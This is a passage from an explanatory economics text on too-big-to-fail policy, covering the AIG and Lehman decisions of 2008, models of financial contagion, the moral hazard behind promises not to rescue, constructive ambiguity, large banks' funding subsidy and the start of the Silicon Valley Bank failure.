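| November 10 | Fed loans to buy CDOs from AIG's swap customers (Maiden Lane III) | 24.3 |
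| November 10 | Treasury investment in AIG | 40 |

The amounts overlap because some later support replaced earlier loans. The House Oversight Committee (2012) puts the total available to AIG at $182 billion, of which it had received $120 billion by September 2009.

### Why the banks received full payment

By November 5, AIG had drawn about $61 billion of the first credit line and was still posting collateral to its swap customers. The New York Fed feared that another downgrade would bankrupt the company. Lending AIG more cash did not solve the problem, because each fall in CDO prices led to new demands for collateral, so the Fed decided to end the swaps.

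Maiden Lane III bought the CDOs from the banks at their market price, and in exchange the banks cancelled the swaps and kept the collateral they already held. For example, if a CDO with a face value of $100 million had fallen to $45 million and AIG had posted $55 million in collateral, the bank got $45 million from Maiden Lane III and kept the $55 million. It therefore received the full $100 million for a security that nobody else would have bought at that price. The largest payments from Maiden Lane III went to the French bank Société Générale and to Goldman Sachs, followed by Merrill Lynch and Deutsche Bank, according to a list that AIG published in March 2009.

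AIG had tried to negotiate discounts with its banks before the New York Fed stepped in. The government's bailout watchdog found in an audit that the New York Fed then made only "limited efforts" to win concessions (O'Hara 2009, *TARP Watchdog*). But the Fed was in a weak bargaining position. Creditors accept less than they are owed when they expect to do worse otherwise, and after September few banks would have believed a threat to let AIG fail. The banks also had valid contracts and already held much of the money as collateral.

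Econlib (2008) proposed that officials tell Goldman Sachs to stop demanding collateral from AIG and wait for actual losses, which would have saved AIG a lot of cash. However, no federal official had the power to suspend an insurance group's contracts or put it through a resolution. The Alvarez chapter stresses that a government agency, unlike a private company, may do only what the law permits. Officials could still have applied informal pressure, especially to Goldman Sachs, which the Fed now supervised and was lending to, but they seem to have applied little.

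The government eventually made about $23 billion on its rescue of AIG. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG* (2013) counts $35.6 billion of gains from the Fed's help, of which $17.5 billion went to the Treasury. But the Treasury lost $12.5 billion on the money it invested through the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), a $700 billion fund that Congress created in October 2008.

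Maiden Lane III earned about $6.6 billion for the public on the CDOs, but that gain does not show that AIG's swaps had been sound. Maiden Lane III bought the CDOs at crisis prices, after AIG had covered their fall from face value with its collateral. The gain also came partly from a market recovery that officials could not count on in 2008, when taxpayers bore the risk.

### Could the Fed lawfully have lent to Lehman?

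Section 13(3) required a loan to be "secured to the satisfaction" of the Reserve Bank that made it. When Bernanke first discussed the bankruptcy before Congress, on September 23, 2008, he said that officials had declined to commit public money because investors had had time to prepare. Two weeks later he said instead that Lehman did not have enough collateral, so a loan would have been illegal. He has kept to this explanation since, and told the inquiry commission that he regretted not being "more straightforward" the first time. Paulson and Geithner also say that the Fed lacked the power to save Lehman.

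Baxter's testimony gives the most detailed defense. To save the Barclays deal, the Fed would have had to guarantee all of Lehman's trading obligations until Barclays' shareholders voted. He called this a "naked" guarantee, with no collateral and no upper limit, which the Fed had no authority to give. It would also have let Barclays complete the deal if Lehman's position improved and walk away if it got worse. Baxter thought a loan to Lehman's parent company would not have worked either, because creditors would have taken the cash and left. AIG, by contrast, could pledge its healthy insurance businesses as collateral.

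Ball thinks an ordinary secured loan would have been enough and that Lehman had enough collateral for one. Lehman reported $600 billion of assets and $572 billion of debts at the end of August. Other financial firms thought Lehman had overvalued its assets by $15 billion to $30 billion, which would put its equity between minus $2 billion and plus $13 billion. So it was close to insolvency, but Section 13(3) did not require a borrower to be solvent.

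Ball then imagines the worst possible run. Of the roughly $570 billion that Lehman owed, $115 billion was long-term unsecured debt that creditors could not demand for at least a year. If everyone else wanted their money at once and Lehman could not sell anything, it would have to borrow $455 billion. Repaying its secured lenders would free the assets they held, so it could offer the Fed about $570 billion of collateral, 25% more than the loan. Ball estimates that Lehman would actually have needed much less, about $88 billion, for some weeks or months. It had at least $131 billion of assets that the Fed's existing facility for investment banks accepted.

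These calculations depend on what the assets were worth. In *Lehman Died, Bagehot Lives*, Cline and Gagnon judge that Lehman was probably deeply insolvent, while the firms the government rescued were arguably solvent. They put Lehman's net worth between minus $100 billion and minus $200 billion, according to Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*. Their title refers to Walter Bagehot, the Victorian writer who said that a central bank should lend freely in a panic, at a high interest rate and against good collateral.

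If Lehman's net worth was minus $100 billion, its assets would have been worth about $470 billion, just enough for Ball's worst case. If it was minus $200 billion, the assets would have fallen about $85 billion short. But the higher estimates of Lehman's losses were made in hindsight and may include losses that the bankruptcy caused.

Nobody at the Fed has published a calculation of the shortfall. The inquiry commission asked Bernanke for the figure in writing, and he did not provide it. Ball found no sign that officials discussed legal barriers before the bankruptcy, and Baxter told the commission that officials had never seriously considered a loan to the parent company. The New York Review of Books recounts a 2014 *New York Times* report that some New York Fed staff had thought a rescue would be legal, but that their view never reached senior officials.

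The Fed also refused to let Lehman's London brokerage borrow from its facility for investment banks, although it gave the London arms of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch access a week later. It let Lehman's New York brokerage pledge only assets it had held on the Friday before the bankruptcy, so Lehman could not gather collateral from its other subsidiaries to fund London. This rule suggests that a lack of collateral was not the only obstacle to a rescue.

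Geithner (2019), in *The Early Phases of the Financial Crisis*, explains that the Fed had some discretion. It could value collateral over a longer period and take "a fair amount of risk", but it had to expect full repayment. He adds that it could lend to a firm close to failure to allow a more orderly liquidation. Lehman's executives began planning something similar on September 14, a six-month wind-down, but dropped the plan when they learned that the Fed would not fund it. The Fed accepted shares in AIG's insurance subsidiaries as collateral, even though the shares had no market price.

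The evidence is fairly strong that the law did not decide whether the Fed rescued Lehman, but weaker on whether a loan would have been safe. A second run could have forced the Fed to lend far more than $88 billion, against assets that few people could value. Equitable Growth's *Lehman Brothers Once Again…* argues that the Fed should not have treated the legal limit as final, since the Bank of England repeatedly broke its charter in nineteenth-century crises and left the government to decide whether to approve. Bernanke, however, told the commission that he was not willing to break the law.

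Ball concludes that Paulson made the decision to let Lehman fail, although only the Fed had the legal power to lend. Critics had attacked Paulson over Bear Stearns and the government's takeover of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac a week earlier, and he told colleagues, "I can't be Mr. Bailout." Ball also thinks that Paulson and the Fed expected Lehman's failure to do less damage than it did. By the time they decided about AIG, they had seen a day of panic, the private loan had collapsed, and AIG could pledge businesses that most people considered sound. Fed officials also thought, incorrectly, that AIG was a bigger danger to money market funds than Lehman, as Crane Data notes from the record of their September 16 meeting.

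In 2010 Congress took away the Fed's power to lend to a single failing firm. Since then, the Fed has been able to use Section 13(3) only for programs open to many borrowers.

### Was the bankruptcy the mistake?

Many people concluded from the events of September 2008 that governments must never again let a firm like Lehman fail. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Fed, said in 2014 that there was little disagreement that Lehman should have been saved (PBS NewsHour, *Six years after Lehman*). Some went further and concluded that taxpayers must guarantee all the debts of every large bank. *Getting Lehman Wrong a Second Time* (Common Dreams, 2009) pointed out that this does not follow, because even if closing Lehman was a disaster, there may be less harmful ways to make creditors share the losses.

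John Taylor, an economist at Stanford, doubts that Lehman's bankruptcy was the main cause of the panic. He argues in *Economic Policy and the Financial Crisis* that government actions belong first on the list of causes. His evidence is the timing. The extra interest banks charge each other for loans of a few months is a common measure of fear in the banking system. It moved only "a bit" on the Monday of the bankruptcy, he writes in *Government Actions and Interventions More Harm Than Good*, and conditions became dramatically worse in October. The Dow Jones share index lost 2,399 points between October 1 and 10 (Taylor, 2014).

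Taylor puts more weight on TARP. On September 23 Paulson and Bernanke asked Congress for the $700 billion with a two-and-a-half-page proposal, and in Taylor's view could not answer questions about it very well. Investors saw that the government had no clear policy. In an interview with Big Think, he called this probably the most damaging part of the episode. His argument also fits the months before, when officials protected Bear's creditors in March, refused to protect Lehman's, and protected AIG's two days later. Nobody could tell which rule would apply to the next firm.

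The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the damage took days to appear. Savers needed time to leave the money market funds, and companies felt the shortage of cash only when their commercial paper came due. The Treasury's guarantee of September 19 also held back some of the panic that Taylor's measure would otherwise have shown. And the government proposed TARP because markets were already in trouble. The inquiry commission's final report dates the worst disruption in postwar American markets from September 15, and Morgan Stanley's chief executive told the commission that his firm faced a run immediately after Lehman failed. A confused response could still have made the panic worse.

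Mishkin (2010), in *Over The Cliff*, calls Lehman's failure a key trigger but considers three other events at least as important: AIG's collapse, the run on the Reserve Primary Fund, and the struggle to get TARP through Congress. The run on the fund resulted directly from Lehman's default, so it should count as part of the damage from the bankruptcy. AIG was mostly a separate problem, since it had told the Fed on the Friday before Lehman filed for bankruptcy that it was running out of cash. Saving Lehman would therefore have prevented a good part of the damage, but officials would still have had a second giant firm, AIG, in trouble within days.

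Lehman's failure was also unusually disorderly. It had hours to prepare, no buyer, and no legal procedure that could keep its business running. Washington Mutual, a large savings bank that regulators closed ten days later, kept serving its depositors under a new owner. The loans to Lehman's New York brokerage suggest that officials could have avoided much of the trouble in London by lending there too. A more orderly closure would have helped the money market funds less. The Reserve Primary Fund lost money because it had lent to Lehman without collateral, and any procedure that imposed losses on such lenders could have started the same run.

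## Why does uncertainty about contagion favor rescue?

The officials who dealt with Continental, LTCM, Lehman and AIG all had to guess how far a failure would spread. It can spread through unpaid debts, forced sales, and the suspicion that similar firms are weak too. Research suggests that unpaid debts alone rarely cause a chain of bank failures. But a general panic does so much damage that even a small chance of one can justify a rescue, and officials can seldom show that the chance is small enough to ignore.

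### Unpaid debts

Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, worked out what each firm in a network pays when some cannot pay in full. In their model, a firm never pays more than it has, and its owners get nothing until its creditors have received everything they are owed. If it cannot pay them in full, the creditors share what it has in proportion to their claims. Economists still use these rules. *Held-to-Maturity Accounting* (2026), for example, uses them to study hidden losses at banks.

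Take three banks, with amounts in millions of dollars:

| Bank | Loans to customers | Loan to another bank | Deposits | Debt to another bank | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 10 (to C) | 50 | 50 (to B) | 5 |
| B | 56 | 50 (to A) | 50 | 50 (to C) | 6 |
| C | 60 | 50 (to B) | 95 | 10 (to A) | 5 |

Suppose A's customers fail to repay 25. A now has 80 and owes 100, so it pays all its creditors 80 cents on the dollar. B gets back 40 of the 50 it lent A, and the loss of 10 exceeds its equity. B then has 96 against debts of 100, so it pays 96 cents on the dollar. C gets back 48 of the 50 it lent B and survives with equity of 3.

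If C had started with equity of only 1, it would have failed too and paid A less than 10. A would then have had less than 80, and the calculation would have to be redone from that lower figure. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a mutually consistent set of payments always exists, and that under mild conditions there is only one.

In this basic version, the banks' owners and depositors merely share the original loss of 25. Real bankruptcies also destroy value through legal costs and delay. If closing A uses up 20 of its remaining 80, A pays 60 cents on the dollar, B loses 20 and pays 86 cents, and C loses 7 and fails. Glasserman and Young (2016) note in their survey of this research, *Contagion in Financial Networks*, that bankruptcy costs make chains of defaults both larger and more likely.

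### Forced sales and bad news

A failure can also hurt a bank that never lent to the failed firm, if it sets off fire sales. *Fire Sales in Finance and Macroeconomics* (Shleifer and Vishny, 2011) defines a fire sale as a forced sale at a distorted price by a firm that cannot otherwise pay its creditors. The price is low because the specialists who would normally pay the most are often in the same trouble and cannot buy. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, including 30 in one kind of bond, and equity of 8. If other banks' forced sales cut the bond's price by 30%, the bank loses 9 and is insolvent at market prices.

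Something similar happened to hedge funds in August 2007. A few needed cash, perhaps because of losses on mortgage securities, and sold shares quickly. Computer programs at funds with similar strategies then sold shares too, and many funds lost heavily within days. Glasserman and Young point out that the losses spread through share prices, without a direct connection between the funds.

One bank's failure may also be bad news about the others. If banks' loans all depend on the same thing, such as house prices, lenders who see one bank fail will charge the rest more to borrow. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2008) show this with a model in *Information Contagion and Bank Herding*.

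Rescuing one firm does little about a weakness that many firms share. Hundreds of American savings and loan institutions, which took deposits and made mortgage loans, failed during the 1980s at a cost of about $160 billion. They had lent each other very little, but rising interest rates had hurt them all, and many had made loans in the same regional property market. Saving the first few would therefore not have saved the rest. Helwege (2010), in *Financial firm bankruptcy and systemic risk*, thinks most financial crises come from shared weaknesses like these.

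### When banks cannot see the network

*Fire Sales in a Model of Complexity* (Caballero and Simsek, 2013) explains how a loss that would bring down only one or two banks can make every bank panic. In their model, the banks form a circle, and each has lent to its neighbor. Each bank knows its own borrower but not how the other banks are linked. When one bank suffers a sudden loss, every other bank must decide whether to keep buying assets or to sell everything and hold cash in case its own borrower doesn't pay. Each prepares for the worst case it cannot rule out.

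Suppose there are 100 banks. Each has 2 in cash and other assets that normally sell for 8, so it can raise 10. Bank 2 has lent 15 to Bank 1, Bank 3 has lent 15 to Bank 2, and so on around the circle. Bank 1 suddenly owes 17 to an outsider, who has first claim on its money.

- **At normal prices**, Bank 1 raises 10, collects 15 from its own borrower, pays the outsider 17 and has 8 left for Bank 2. Bank 2 is 7 short, which it can cover. Only Bank 1 fails.
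- **At half price**, each bank can raise only 6. Bank 1 has 4 left for Bank 2, which is 11 short and fails. Bank 3 is then 5 short and just survives.

Even in the worse case, only two of the 100 banks fail. But 98 banks know only that they did not lend to Bank 1, and any of them might be in Bank 3's position. If they expect low prices, all 98 sell their assets and hoard cash. That leaves no bank in the circle to buy, so prices fall and new investment stops. If they expect normal prices, they know they are safe and keep buying, which keeps prices normal. The same loss can therefore lead to calm or panic, although in this example a loss of up to 12 always ends calmly and one above 20 always causes a panic.

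If the 100 banks split Bank 1's debt, each would pay only 0.17, and Caballero and Simsek show that such a bailout can leave every bank better off. But a single bank's 0.17 makes no noticeable difference, so each would rather let the others pay. The New York Fed faced a similar problem in 1998, when it brought LTCM's creditors together.

Other remedies would also work in the model. A government could promise to buy assets at a minimum price, which would prevent the panic in this example. If the banks could see the whole circle, 98 of them would know they were safe. Regulators and banks had very little of this information in 2008. The model treats the loss as a complete surprise, so it cannot show whether banks would have taken more risk beforehand if they had expected a bailout.

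### How often do failures spread?

*Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* (Upper, 2011) reviewed more than 15 studies that used actual or estimated loans between real banks. Most assumed that one bank had failed and counted how many others its unpaid debts would bring down. The studies suggest that chains of failures are rare but could be severe. In the worst simulated cases for Belgium, Italy and Britain, the failures brought down banks with 16% to 20% of the system's assets, while studies of Sweden and Hungary found little danger. *Assessing interbank contagion using simulated networks* similarly found that the effects were negligible in the vast majority of artificial networks and serious in a small percentage.

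In *Financial Firm Bankruptcy and Contagion*, Helwege and Zhang (2014) studied 88 financial firms that went bankrupt. The average claim of a publicly traded creditor was 0.05% of its assets and about 0.25% of the market value of its shares. The largest claim was 12% of the creditor's market value, which would hurt the creditor but not ruin it. Creditors' shares fell by about 1% in the five days around the bankruptcy filing. Helwege and Zhang found no case in which one bankruptcy caused a second and the second caused a third.

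These findings are less reassuring than they look. The study covered only creditors with publicly traded shares, so it left out the Reserve Primary Fund, whose small loss on Lehman set off the run on money market funds. It also could not show what would have happened if governments had let more giant firms fail. Upper cites a count of 104 failures, mainly of large banks, and almost three quarters of them involved some kind of bailout. He knew of no bank that had failed because of losses on loans to other banks. That could mean the danger is small, or that governments have usually stepped in before it appeared.

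The simulations also mostly assume that banks do nothing while their partners get into trouble, whereas real banks stop lending. Upper describes a simulation by Müller (2006) in which all Swiss banks called in their loans to one another at once. Banks with almost 90% of the system's assets ran out of cash, but those that became insolvent held just under 5%. A study that counted only insolvencies would have missed most of the damage. Upper doubts that even the best simulation would have predicted the effects of Lehman's failure. No major firm failed because of what Lehman owed it, but uncertainty about possible losses paralyzed lending.

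Tabor and Zhang (2020), in *Capital, Contagion, And Financial Crises*, found that the panic hit some banks with more capital and cash harder than others with less. Market correlation, roughly how closely banks' market values moved together, strongly predicted which banks suffered. Investors were probably judging banks partly by how much they resembled one another.

### The official's choice

An official deciding whether to rescue a firm can compare two average costs. Let R be the cost of the rescue, and M the later cost of moral hazard, the extra risk that firms take because they expect others to bear part of the loss. If the firm fails, F is the direct loss, p is the chance that the failure spreads, and L is the further loss if it does. The rescue is cheaper on average if

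R + M < F + pL

which is the same as saying that p is greater than (R + M − F) / L.

Suppose that a rescue costs $40 billion, the firm's failure would directly cost $10 billion, and a general crisis would cost another $2,000 billion. If officials ignore moral hazard, a rescue is worthwhile when the probability that the failure causes a general crisis exceeds 30/2,000, or 1.5%. If they add $60 billion for moral hazard, the threshold rises to 90/2,000, or 4.5%. So even when moral hazard costs more than the rescue itself, a one-in-20 chance of a general crisis is enough to justify the rescue.

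Nobody can measure p this precisely. Even if p were 4.5%, there would be about a one-in-four chance that none of 30 similar firms' failures would spread. To be 95% confident that p was below 1.5%, officials would need to see about 200 failures in a row that did not spread. One adviser may therefore put p at 1% and another at 5%, and they would recommend opposite decisions without either being able to prove the other wrong.

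The estimate of L, the cost of a crisis, matters just as much and is also a guess. If a crisis would cost $500 billion, the threshold with moral hazard is 18%, and the case for rescue is much weaker. The formula also assumes that a rescue removes the danger completely. If a rescue only reduces the chance of a crisis from 6% to 3%, the gain is three percentage points, less than the 4.5 needed in the example.

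### Who gets the blame

Suppose the official knows that p is 1%. Closing the firm costs $30 billion on average, which is less than the $40 billion for the rescue even before counting moral hazard. But an official who closes it takes a 1% chance of being blamed for a $2,000 billion crisis. A rescue wastes money in 99 cases out of 100, but nobody can prove the waste because the failure never happened. For example, nobody can test Kevin Dowd's claim that LTCM would have survived without the Fed, whereas everyone saw what followed Lehman's bankruptcy.

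Critics do attack officials for rescues, and Paulson's wish to avoid another one may have contributed to Lehman's failure. Critics can point to the money spent and the creditors who received it, but they cannot show that closing the firm would have been safe. An official can therefore always reply that the rescue prevented something worse.

Even an official who doesn't care about blame may have a reason to avoid closing a bank. A closure can make depositors doubt the supervisor who had considered the bank sound, and then doubt the other banks that supervisor oversees.

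### Keeping options open

Bernanke argued for dealing with the emergency first and the causes later. In a CBS interview that Helwege and Zhang quote, he imagined a neighbor who smokes in bed and sets fire to his house. You might be tempted to let it burn, but not if your house is next door and the whole town is made of wood. The analogy assumes the fire would spread, but officials usually don't know whether a firm's failure would.

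A better argument for acting first is that a government can close a firm after rescuing it, but can't easily revive one that has collapsed. This makes temporary support attractive when officials expect to learn more soon. With the earlier figures of 1% for p and $60 billion for moral hazard, a full rescue costs $100 billion, and closing the firm at once costs $30 billion on average. If $5 billion keeps the firm open for a month, and examiners then know for certain whether its failure would spread, the government closes it in 99 cases out of 100 at a cost of $10 billion and rescues it in the remaining case for $100 billion. The average cost is $15.9 billion (5 + 9.9 + 1), about half the cost of closing the firm immediately.

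Few investigations are that conclusive, and temporary support has drawbacks that the example leaves out. While the firm stays open, creditors who would have shared the losses can get paid in full and leave. The government may also have to promise so much that it gives up the choice it wanted to keep. For example, once the FDIC had guaranteed Continental's depositors and general creditors, it could no longer impose losses on them without breaking its word. LTCM's creditors kept more freedom because they controlled the fund they had rescued.

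## Why do promises not to rescue break?

A firm that expects a rescue can take more risk. A government can try to prevent this by announcing in advance that it will rescue nobody. American officials have said this about banks, and more recently about AI companies. The promise is easy to make, but keeping it can be very expensive.

### Time inconsistency

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed why a sensible government might break a promise it sincerely made. One of its examples is a flood plain where society would be better off if nobody lived, because dams and levees cost too much. The government therefore says it will not build any. But once people have built houses there, protecting them is worth the money. People foresee this, so they build the houses anyway, and the government then builds the dams and levees.

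Promises not to rescue are time-inconsistent, meaning that the policy that is best to announce in advance is no longer best to carry out when the time comes. By then people have already decided where to live or how much to borrow, so a government that does what is best from that point on has no reason to consider how expecting its help influenced those decisions. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), published when the two economists won the Nobel prize, stresses that the problem does not come from a conflict between the government and its citizens, or from unforeseen events.

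Governments do keep some promises of this kind. Once somebody has invented a product, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but few people would propose abolishing patents for that reason. A patent holder can also go to court to enforce the promise, whereas nobody has a comparable right to insist that a bank fail.

### A firm that expects rescue

Suppose a firm can choose between two projects. The safe one earns 5. The risky one has an 80% chance of earning 10 and a 20% chance of failing. If it fails and the government doesn't rescue the firm, the owners lose 20 and the rest of society loses 100. If the government does rescue the firm, the owners lose nothing and the rest of society loses 30.

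If the risky project fails, the government can pay 30 to avoid a loss of 100, so it always rescues the firm. The firm works this out before it chooses:

| Average value to the firm | If it expects rescue | If it expects no rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Safe project | 5 | 5 |
| Risky project | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |

The firm therefore takes the risk, gaining 3 more on average than it would from the safe project. The rest of society pays an average of 6 (a 20% chance of a rescue that costs 30). If the firm had believed a promise not to rescue it, it would have chosen the safe project, and the government would never have had to refuse a rescue.

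The government could prove that it is serious by letting one firm fail. That would cost 70 more than a rescue. Even if every firm believed the government from then on, society would save only 6 each time a firm faced this choice. Recovering the 70 would take 12 such choices, and few officials stay in office that long.

Stern (2000), then president of the Minneapolis Fed, adds in *Thoughts on Designing Credible Policies After Financial Modernization* that officials may tell themselves a rescue is a one-time event. But creditors can see that the next official will face the same choice.

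Stern doubted that a legal ban on bailouts would help much, because officials would still fear a collapse and could get around the ban with emergency legislation or central bank loans. He also doubted that penalties would be strong enough. A 1991 law introduced the FDIC's least-cost rule, which officials can waive only by vote. Stern thought these votes looked much like what officials had done informally for Continental Illinois.

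Stern had more hope for measures that reduce the damage from a failure. For example, the government could make uninsured creditors bear a loss large enough to make them careful but too small to bankrupt them. In the game, if a failure cost society less than 30, the government would let the firm fail even without a promise. He also thought it might help to appoint officials who worry more than most about the future cost of bailouts.

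In 1999 Frederic Mishkin proposed a compromise in which the government would never protect the creditors of the first large institution to fail in a crisis, but could protect those of later ones. Lenders would have to worry that their bank might be the first to fail. In 2008 officials did the reverse, protecting Bear Stearns's creditors but not Lehman's.

### Moral hazard when the owners lose everything

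In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) uses the term "charity hazard" for moral hazard that arises because people expect the government to bear the loss.

The game above understates what owners can lose in a rescue. At Continental and AIG, the owners lost most or all of their investment, while the creditors received full payment. If owners lose 20 in a rescue, as they would in a failure, the risky project is worth only 4 to them, and they should choose the safe one.

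However, creditors who expect full payment charge less. If they charge 2 less for financing the risky project, success earns the firm 12 and the project is worth 5.6 (0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 20). The firm then takes the risk even though its owners expect nothing from a rescue.

Creditors who expect a rescue also react less when a firm becomes riskier. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing within a year, and its lenders would lose 40 cents on the dollar if it failed. They need about 0.8 percentage points of extra interest to cover that expected loss. If they think the government would rescue them three times out of four, they need only 0.2. If the bank then doubles its chance of failing to 4%, the extra interest rises by 0.8 points when lenders expect no rescue, but by only 0.2 when they expect one three times out of four.

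Lacker (2024) traces this expectation to the mid-1960s, when the Federal Reserve began lending to failing banks so that the FDIC could delay closing them. Uninsured creditors used the delay to get their money out, and after enough of these cases, investors came to believe that part of the financial system was too big to fail.

### Constructive ambiguity

Officials who can't credibly refuse help can still avoid promising it. Gerald Corrigan, president of the New York Fed, recommended this to a Senate committee in May 1990, calling it "constructive ambiguity" about what the authorities would do, how and when. Wrightson's *E. Gerald Corrigan* records him as saying that investors dislike such uncertainty, but "that is just the point". Walter Bagehot, by contrast, had argued in 1873 that a central bank should announce in advance how it would lend.

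In the game, let q be the probability that the firm attaches to a rescue. The risky project is then worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − q) × 20 = 4 + 4q

which is more than 5 whenever q is above 0.25. Vagueness therefore works only if the firm thinks a rescue is quite unlikely. The limit also depends on the gamble. If success paid 11 instead of 10, the firm would take the risk at any q above 0.05.

A firm that judged its chances by past cases would probably put q much higher. Upper cites a count of 104 bank failures in which the authorities rescued roughly 70% of the banks. At q = 0.7, the risky project is worth 6.8. The largest banks could reasonably have expected even better odds of rescue.

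*Optimal Bail-Out, Conditionality and Creative Ambiguity* (Freixas, 1999) gives a theoretical defense of ambiguity. In the model, a central bank that can commit to a policy does best to rescue some failing banks and not others, as if at random. If it can't commit, it rescues a bank whenever that is cheaper than letting it fail, and banks exploit this. But if a bank's failure would be costly enough, the central bank does best to always rescue it, even if it can commit. Ambiguity is therefore least useful for the largest banks, which Corrigan especially had in mind.

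Random rescues are also hard to carry out. To keep q at 0.2, the government would have to let four out of five failing firms collapse, including some that were merely unlucky. In the game, each failure would then cost society 86 on average, compared with 30 for a rescue. *A dynamic analysis of bank bailouts and constructive ambiguity* finds that such a policy can lead a bank to hold more capital and cash than required, but its model also assumes that the authorities can commit to the odds.

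Other critics worry about how vagueness affects everyone else. Vinogradov (2012), in *Destructive effects of constructive ambiguity in risky times*, points out that bankers and depositors may disagree about how likely a rescue is even if they know the same facts about the economy. If depositors are more pessimistic than bankers, they may keep their money out of banks, leaving sound businesses without loans. Vagueness can also help officials put off dealing with a weak bank. Enoch (1997), in *Transparency and Ambiguity in Central Bank Safety Net Operations*, wanted to limit this danger by making officials explain their decisions afterwards.

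Stern objects to constructive ambiguity because officials who oppose bailouts gain nothing by hiding it. Creditors would find out only by losing money, after years of lending at interest rates that were too low. If officials do bail out a bank, vagueness loses most of its benefit. Russell thinks constructive ambiguity stayed credible in Canada only because the government had refused to let the country's largest banks merge.

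### Too many to fail

A small bank can't expect a rescue if it fails alone, because another bank can buy it. If many small banks fail together, there are too few healthy buyers, and the government has to save some of the failed ones. Acharya and Yorulmazer, in *Too many to fail*, show that this gives banks, especially small ones, a reason to make the same bets.

Suppose two banks each have a risky project like the one in the game, and the government rescues them only if both fail. If only one fails, the other buys it at a bargain price and gains 5.

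- **Different bets**: there is a 16% chance that a given bank fails alone and loses 20, and a 16% chance that it gets to buy the other. The project is worth 8 − 3.2 + 0.8 = 5.6 to each bank, and both fail 4% of the time.
- **The same bet**: either both succeed or both fail and the government rescues them. The project is worth 8 to each bank, and both fail 20% of the time.

Each bank therefore prefers the same bet, although it makes a joint failure five times as likely. The banks would choose different bets only if buying a failed competitor were worth more than 20. In a later model, which Farhi and Tirole summarize, Acharya and Yorulmazer suggest that the government make such purchases more valuable by subsidizing healthy banks to take over failed ones, instead of bailing the failed ones out. This has a similar effect in the crisis but rewards banks for choosing different bets.

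*Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) examines help that reaches every bank at once, such as a cut in interest rates. Much of the cost of a cut is the same whether it saves three banks or thirty. If the cut costs the economy 50 and each bank failure would cost 10, the central bank will cut rates to save six troubled banks but not four. Farhi and Tirole conclude that it is "unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles," because a bank that relies on short-term debt is fairly safe if most others do too, but in danger if few do.

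Breaking up large banks would not help in their model, because thirty small banks with the same total debt as three large ones would force the same rate cut. They recommend limiting short-term debt in advance, starting with the banks that officials would be most tempted to save. This is equivalent to a law against building houses on the flood plain.

Bank size may still matter because a large bank knows that its own borrowing affects whether the government steps in, while a small bank's rescue depends on whether enough other banks get into trouble. In a model of banking that includes this difference, raising the five largest banks' share of assets from 50% to 70% increases banks' average debt from 90.1% to 93.6% of assets. That cuts the equity available to absorb losses by about a third.

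Some evidence suggests that governments behave as these models assume. Brown and Dinc studied bank failures in 21 emerging markets in the 1990s and found that governments were less likely to take over or close a failing bank when the rest of the banking system was weak. This supports the theory's assumption about governments, but does not show that banks chose similar risks in the hope of a joint rescue.

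### How much cheaper do large banks borrow?

If lenders expect a government to rescue large banks, they will probably charge those banks less interest than equally risky small ones. Economists treat the difference as a subsidy because taxpayers carry a risk that lenders would otherwise charge for. Digital Finance Analytics' *When Are Banks Too Big To Fail?*, a summary of a Bank of England review, notes that expected rescues make borrowing costs too low and less sensitive to risk.

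Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2013) found that, after adjusting for risk, large American financial firms paid about 0.28 percentage points less on their bonds than small ones on average from 1990 to 2010, and over 1.2 points less in 2009. They valued this subsidy at nearly $100 billion in 2010. Schweikhard and Tsesmelidakis estimated that the largest firms saved $120 billion from 2007 to 2010, including $53 billion at Citigroup. The Center for Economic and Policy Research estimated the subsidy at $34 billion a year for 18 banks, based on how much the gap in borrowing costs between large and small banks had widened since late 2008.

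These totals depend heavily on which debts the estimate covers. Bloomberg View put the subsidy at $83 billion a year for the ten largest banks, based on a borrowing advantage of 0.8 percentage points. That implies more than $10 trillion of subsidized borrowing, which must include insured deposits that would be cheap even if no one expected a rescue. Large banks may also borrow more cheaply because they are more diversified or because their bonds are easier to sell. The American Action Forum's *Reconsidering Too Big to Fail* therefore questions attempts to put a number on the advantage.

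Large banks' borrowing advantage shrank after the crisis. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, used 42 statistical models to compare the bond costs of large and small banks. All 42 showed large banks paying less in 2008 and 2009, but more than half showed them paying more from 2011 to 2013. *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, by Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, also found that investors considered a bailout of the largest US banks much less likely after Lehman failed than before.

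Part of the change may reflect calmer markets, since the prospect of a rescue is worth little when nobody expects a failure. When the Government Accountability Office assumed that banks in 2013 were as risky as they had been during the crisis, most of its models again showed an advantage for large banks.

A policy change in Germany offers better evidence that guarantees lead banks to take more risk than cheap borrowing does, since cheap borrowing alone does not prove it. In 2001 the German government agreed to phase out its guarantees for public savings banks. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014) found that these banks then stopped lending to their riskiest borrowers, while German banks that had never had the guarantee made no such change. But the guarantee was written into law, so it probably had a stronger effect than lenders' hope of a rescue would.

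### Silicon Valley Bank

One stated purpose of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act was "to protect the American taxpayer by ending bailouts". A run on Silicon Valley Bank tested this promise in March 2023. It was only the 16th-largest US bank, and it had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured. Customers withdrew $42 billion on March 9, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day.

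When regulators closed the bank on Friday, the FDIC planned to make the uninsured depositors share the losses. They would receive part of their money within a week and more as the FDIC sold the bank's assets. This plan was close to the "modified payoff" that the FDIC had considered impractical for Continental in 1984.

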